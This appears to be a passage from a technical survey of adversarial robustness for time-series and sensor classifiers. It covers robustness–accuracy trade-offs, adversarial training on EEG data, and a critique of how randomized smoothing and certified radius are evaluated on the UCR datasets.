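To fully reverse the mean of the weak readings, the attacker needs a limit of at least twice that mean. Most of the time-series studies described earlier used a limit of about 0.1. At that limit, the average of the 100 readings is still right in Φ(2) = 97.7% of windows, which is better than the reliable reading. The average becomes less accurate than that reading only at a limit of about 0.14. Longer windows need a smaller mean for high accuracy, so a smaller attack can reverse it. With the 3,000 numbers of a CAPTURE-24 window, a mean of 0.055 is enough for 99.9% accuracy, and a limit of 0.11 is enough to reverse that mean.

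That calculation assumes independent noise, which is doubtful for sensors that take 100 readings a second. Suppose the 100 readings come in ten runs of ten, with the same noise throughout each run. The average then has a standard deviation of 0.32 and is right only 83% of the time. The best combination of the weak readings with the reliable one reaches 95.8% accuracy, so a robust classifier loses less than one percentage point of clean accuracy.

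An attacker must know a window's class to choose which direction to shift it, whereas a badly calibrated sensor adds the same offset to every window. An offset of +0.6 causes the model to misclassify almost all sitting windows but makes walking easier to recognise. Protection against a few known faults can therefore reduce clean accuracy less than protection against digital tampering does.

The most important premise is that nothing robust is more than 95% reliable. A majority vote of three independent robust readings, each 95% reliable, would be right 99.3% of the time, and the conflict between robustness and accuracy would nearly disappear. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they assume no classifier for their data is both robust and very accurate. For photographs, the usual evidence that such a classifier exists is human vision. Nobody reads acceleration traces with comparable skill,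 so whether one exists is an open question for many sensor tasks.

### When training data are scarce

Adversarial training can also raise clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues trained image classifiers on datasets of different sizes. With few examples, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on handwritten digits. As the training set grew, the improvement shrank, and then adversarial training lowered clean accuracy.

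In 30 training windows, the average of a reading unrelated to the class will still differ from zero in the direction of the class by chance, typically by 1/√30, or about 0.18. Ordinary training may give such a reading weight. Adversarial training with a limit of 0.2 tends to give no weight to any reading whose average is smaller than the limit, so it removes most of these accidental cues. With 3,000 windows, chance averages are only about 0.018, and most of what the same limit removes is real information.

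Sensor benchmarks are often small. CBF, a simulated dataset in the UCR archive, has 30 training series, while CAPTURE-24 has 922,199 windows. A developer who makes a model robust without losing clean accuracy on a small dataset can't assume the same will be true after a year of recording more data.

On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, raising clean accuracy lowered robust accuracy in one network but not in another. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains two networks on perturbations of several sizes and varies how often training uses clean images. In the larger network, more clean images raised clean accuracy from 94.2% to 94.6% but lowered accuracy under perturbations with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 from 48.3% to 46.6%. In the smaller network, clean accuracy rose from 92.1% to 92.8% and robust accuracy at the same limit rose from 43.5% to 44.9%.

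None of these figures shows how much a defence reduces clean accuracy, because that requires the clean accuracy of the same network without any defence. *VanillaBench* (2026) argues that research on adversarial training usually reports the gain in robustness but omits this baseline.

### Aligned brain signals

Brain–computer interfaces classify electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of brain activity from electrodes on the scalp, for example by the movement a person is imagining. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and EEGs also differ greatly between people. Alignment-based adversarial training (ABAT), which Chen, Wang and Wu introduced in 2024, reduces these differences before training on attacked windows.

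Euclidean alignment, the subject of *Revisiting Euclidean Alignment for Transfer Learning in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025), is a common way to align the data. It averages the covariance matrices of all of a person's windows and multiplies each window by the inverse square root of that average, so each person's average covariance becomes the identity matrix. With a single channel, this only changes the scale. If one person's signal has a variance of 4 and another's 0.25, alignment halves the first signal and doubles the second.

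The scaling also changes the threat model. A perturbation limit of 0.1 on the aligned signals allows a change of 0.2 in the first person's original units but only 0.05 in the second's. Robust accuracies measured with and without alignment at the same nominal limit can therefore reflect attacks of different sizes.

Chen, Wang and Wu report that ABAT made three convolutional networks both more accurate and more robust on five EEG datasets. *PAT* (2024) adds transfer from other people's data or models under three kinds of privacy restriction, and reports gains in accuracy and robustness under all three, also on five datasets. In 2025, the same research group published a benchmark of defences, *Data alignment based adversarial defense benchmark for EEG-based BCIs*.

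These results contradict the claim that robustness always reduces accuracy compared with ordinary practice, but not Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the best possible classifier for given data. Alignment and data from other people can each improve accuracy without adversarial training. The adversarial step's effect on clean accuracy is therefore the difference in accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training on the same aligned data.

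Recent figures from another group show how much there is to defend against. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, tested networks without adversarial training on recordings of nine people imagining four kinds of movement. They ran PGD with 20 steps from five random starts and a limit of 0.005 on the standardized signal:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 57.4% | 22.8% |
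| EEGNet, half its weights removed | 58.4% | 23.6% |
| EEGNet, 70% of its weights removed | 26.0% | 24.0% |
| ShallowConvNet | 57.7% | 42.4% |

The two intact networks have almost the same clean accuracy, but their robust accuracy differs by 20 points. A developer may therefore be able to gain robustness without losing clean accuracy by choosing a different architecture. The network with 70% of its weights removed loses only two points under attack, because its accuracy is already about as low as guessing among four labels. Rehman and Shafique rightly count it as a failure rather than a robust model.

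### Smoothing on six datasets

Dong and colleagues' study of randomized smoothing gives the most detailed picture of its cost on time series. Dong and colleagues used six single-channel datasets from the UCR archive:

- ChlorineConcentration has 467 training series, 3,840 test series and three classes.
- SyntheticControl has 300 training series, 300 test series and six classes.
- CBF has 30 training series, 900 test series and three classes.
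- CricketX, CricketY and CricketZ record movement, and each has 390 training series, 390 test series and twelve classes.

They trained three kinds of network with noise levels from 0.1 to 1.6 and used the same noise for smoothing, with 1,000 noisy copies of each series. The networks were InceptionTime, which is convolutional, LSTM-FCN, which combines a recurrent and a convolutional part, and MACNN, which adds attention to convolutions. For a single InceptionTime network, accuracy and average certified radius were:

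| Noise level | ChlorineConcentration | CBF | SyntheticControl | CricketX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.1%, 0.144 | 99.9%, 0.248 | 99.7%, 0.247 | 82.3%, 0.230 |
| 0.2 | 74.6%, 0.188 | 100.0%, 0.494 | 99.7%, 0.490 | 83.3%, 0.436 |
| 0.4 | 59.5%, 0.243 | 100.0%, 0.979 | 99.7%, 0.902 | 83.1%, 0.814 |
| 0.8 | 56.1%, 0.816 | 99.7%, 1.576 | 100.0%, 1.245 | 82.3%, 1.463 |
| 1.6 | 54.8%, 3.228 | 93.1%, 2.051 | 98.7%, 1.182 | 78.5%, 2.078 |

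Accuracy falls by only 7 points on CBF across the whole range, but by 27 on ChlorineConcentration. The distance between classes largely explains this difference. If two windows from different classes are a distance D apart, the best classifier labels a noisy copy of either one correctly with probability Φ(D/(2σ)). Belkhouja and Doppa found that some chlorine windows with different labels are only 0.3 apart. For such a pair, the probability falls from 93% at σ = 0.1 to 54% at σ = 1.6. For windows 8 apart, it would still be 99% at σ = 1.6. The three classes of CBF differ in the shape of a long event, which remains recognisable under heavy noise.

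The chlorine model with the lowest accuracy has by far the largest average radius in the table. A classifier that always names the most common class would have an unlimited true radius, because no perturbation can change its output, and its accuracy would equal that class's share of the data. Dong and colleagues don't report that share, but at σ = 1.6 all twelve of their chlorine models, from three architectures and four smoothing methods, score between 53.7% and 55.1%. This narrow range suggests that most of them have learned little more than to name the most common class.

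The close pairs of chlorine windows support the same conclusion, because when both windows in a pair have radii near 3, at least one of their labels must be wrong.

### Masks in place of several networks

Dong and colleagues' own contribution is a cheaper way to increase the radius. An ensemble of five networks gives steadier outputs than one network but takes five times as long to train. Their *self-ensemble* trains a single network and imitates an ensemble with masks:

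1. During training, add Gaussian noise to each window and set about 10% of its readings to zero, with a new random mask each time.
2. Before deployment, draw five masks and keep them fixed.
3. For every noisy copy of a window, run the network on the five masked versions and average the outputs. The label with the highest average gets one vote.
4. Count the votes over all noisy copies and compute the radius as usual.

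One type of mask removes scattered readings, and the other removes continuous stretches.

The averaging works by reducing variance. Suppose the correct label's lead over its only rival varies between noisy copies with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The vote share is Φ(1) = 84%, and the radius is σ. If the outputs for the five masked versions have a correlation of 0.5, averaging lowers the variance to (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 0.6. The vote share rises to 90% and the radius to 1.29σ. But if the wrong label leads, averaging raises its vote share in the same way and makes the error more stable.

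On ChlorineConcentration, the self-ensemble took about as long to train as one network, or a fifth as long as five networks. Deployment takes no less computation than with five networks, since each noisy copy of the input still needs five runs. The fall detector discussed earlier would need 50,000 evaluations a second.

On the three Cricket datasets, InceptionTime with masks usually had a slightly larger average radius than the single network. Masks had mixed effects on accuracy at low noise and mostly lowered it at high noise. For CricketX at σ = 1.6, scattered masks raised the average radius from 2.08 to 2.19 and lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 75.4%. That drop is a difference of only twelve of the 390 test series.

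Masks worked less well for LSTM-FCN. At σ = 0.1, scattered masks lowered its accuracy on the Cricket datasets by 3.6 to 5.4 points, whereas InceptionTime's changed by at most 1.3 points. Dong and colleagues explain that a recurrent network depends on every reading in the sequence, while a convolution can use neighbouring readings to compensate for a gap. They therefore recommend masks only for convolutional and attention-based networks.

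Their own results don't fully support this advice. On SyntheticControl at σ = 1.6, scattered masks lowered LSTM-FCN's accuracy from 98.3% to 85.7%, but InceptionTime's fell from 98.7% to 45.0%. The zeros may be part of the problem for both models. In a z-normalized series, zero is the mean, so a network can't distinguish a gap from a real reading equal to the mean.

Masking raised InceptionTime's average radius on SyntheticControl from 1.18 to 1.47 but cut its number of correct classifications by more than half. Comparing the models by radius alone would therefore favor the masked one.

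Dong and colleagues also attacked the models with PGD at σ = 0.4. On ChlorineConcentration, with an L2 limit of 0.25, the attack succeeded on 98% of windows when the model had no defence, 55% with a single smoothed network, and 24% with scattered masks. Raising the limit to 1.0 increased the success rate against scattered masks to 84%. On CricketX, with a limit of 1.0, the attack succeeded on 67% of windows with no defence, 32% with a single smoothed network, and 33% or 39% with masks.

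The attack's 24% success rate must count only windows that the model labelled correctly before the attack, since the smoothed chlorine models mislabel about 40% of windows at this noise level even without one. If about 58% are correct and 76% of those withstand the attack, robust accuracy is about 44%. If the estimate above is right, a classifier that always predicts the largest class would score around 54%, and no attack could reduce that.

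### An average radius that includes errors

The chlorine results also show that Dong and colleagues' average radii must include the radii of wrong predictions. On CBF at σ = 0.1, where the networks are almost always right, several models have an average radius of 0.248 and none has a larger one. The largest radius a window can get is therefore about 2.48σ, or 3.97 at σ = 1.6. At that noise level on ChlorineConcentration, InceptionTime with masks that remove stretches has an accuracy of 54.5% and an average radius of 3.752. If wrong predictions counted as zero, the average couldn't exceed 0.545 × 3.97 = 2.16.

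The ceiling looks too high. With 1,000 agreeing votes and an error probability of 0.001, Cohen and colleagues' theorem gives a radius of at most 2.46σ, and the older bound that Dong and colleagues say they use gives about 2.03σ. Dong and colleagues' software may have estimated the vote shares less cautiously than their description implies, in which case the largest radii are about a fifth too large.

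The standard definition of average certified radius counts a wrong prediction as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows that a classifier with poor accuracy can still have a high average. A constant classifier is right on every window of one class, and its radius on those windows grows without limit as the number of noisy copies increases. With enough copies, its average over all windows exceeds any target.

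They compare a constant classifier for two equally common classes with one that gives the correct label 90% of the votes on every input. With σ = 1, the average radii are:

| Noisy copies | Constant classifier | 90% of votes correct on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers by average changes twice, although the classifiers themselves stay the same. With more than 200 copies, the constant classifier has the larger average, even though the other classifier labels every input correctly.

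The average radius also favours easy inputs. Raising one window's vote share from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.76σ to its radius, as much as raising an uncertified window's share to 78%. Sun and colleagues found that the training methods with the best average radii on CIFAR-10 gave hard images lower vote shares than plain training with noise did. They obtained the highest average radius on that dataset by discarding hard images during training, giving easy ones more weight and pushing the easy images' vote shares even closer to 1. A fall detector trained this way could become very stable on ordinary walking and stop recognising unusual falls.

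*Certified accuracy at a stated radius* avoids most of this, because each window counts only once and an easy one can't offset an error on a hard one. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) notes that abstentions count as failures. It also warns against comparing this measure directly with attack results that include only windows the model labelled correctly before the attack. If a model labels 80% of windows correctly and 90% of those withstand an attack, the comparable figure is 72%.

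A classifier that always predicts the largest class has certified accuracy equal to that class's share of the data at every radius, so that share should appear next to the result. When classes are very unequal, as with the credit-card detector, the developer also needs certified accuracy for each class. Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the whole distribution of vote shares for the correct label, so that readers can calculate certified accuracy at any radius and with any number of copies.

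### Choosing the noise level

A higher σ generally makes a smoothed model more robust and less accurate, as *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* (2026) states in its work on a gas sensor, but too high a σ can reduce both robustness and accuracy. On SyntheticControl, raising σ from 0.8 to 1.6 lowered both the accuracy of the single InceptionTime network and its average radius.

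Sampling alone can cause such a decline. The window with a score of 0.3 in the toy walking classifier lies 0.6 from the boundary, whatever the noise level. With 1,000 copies and a typical vote, the certified radius is:

| Noise level | Votes for "walking" | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 977 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 885 | 0.52 |
| 1.0 | 726 | 0.47 |
| 2.0 | 618 | 0.35 |
| 4.0 | 560 | 0.11 |

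If σ is too low, the certified radius is small even when the vote is unanimous. Raising σ too far makes the vote close, and the allowance for sampling error then takes up most of the margin.

Noise can also remove a class from the smoothed model's predictions entirely. Suppose the base model predicts "limping" when a single reading lies between −1 and 1, and "walking" otherwise. For a reading of 0, it predicts "limping" on 95% of noisy copies at σ = 0.5 and 68% at σ = 1.0. At σ = 1.5 the share falls to 49.5%, and it is lower still for any other reading, so the smoothed model never predicts "limping". *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) analyses this effect for bounded and cone-shaped decision regions and finds that certified radii first grow with σ and then fall to zero, at a smaller σ for narrower cones.

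The developer should therefore start from the radius that the application needs, not from σ. If a monitor has to withstand a spike of 0.5, the required L2 radius is 0.5. With 1,000 copies, σ must be at least 0.5/2.46 = 0.20, and at that level every copy has to agree. The required lower bound on the vote share is Φ(0.5/σ), which is 97.7% at σ = 0.25, 84% at σ = 0.5 and 69% at σ = 1.0. A higher σ lowers the required share but makes each copy harder to label, and only a test can show which effect is stronger:

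1. Train a separate base model for each candidate noise level, such as 0.25, 0.35, 0.5 and 0.7.
2. Measure certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 on validation windows, separately for each class.
3. Discard every noise level at which clean accuracy falls below what the application can tolerate, compared with an undefended model.
4. Choose the level with the highest certified accuracy among the rest, and measure it once more on windows that played no part in the choice.

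The CBF results show how far this choice can differ from the one with the largest average radius. At σ = 0.4, the single InceptionTime network labels every test series correctly. Its average radius is 0.979 and the ceiling is 0.992, so at most about 3% of the series can have a radius below 0.5. If the reported radii are correct, certified accuracy at 0.5 is therefore at least about 97%. At σ = 1.6, the average radius is twice as large, but certified accuracy can't exceed the clean accuracy of 93.1%.

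With many classes, the choice of formula can also affect the best σ. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the full formula, which also uses the runner-up's share, helps most at high noise levels, where votes spread over several labels. If the leading label has 45% of the votes and the runner-up 15%, the short formula certifies nothing, but the full one gives a radius of 0.46σ before any allowance for sampling error. A developer who used only the short formula on a twelve-class problem such as CricketX might choose a lower noise level than the model could handle.
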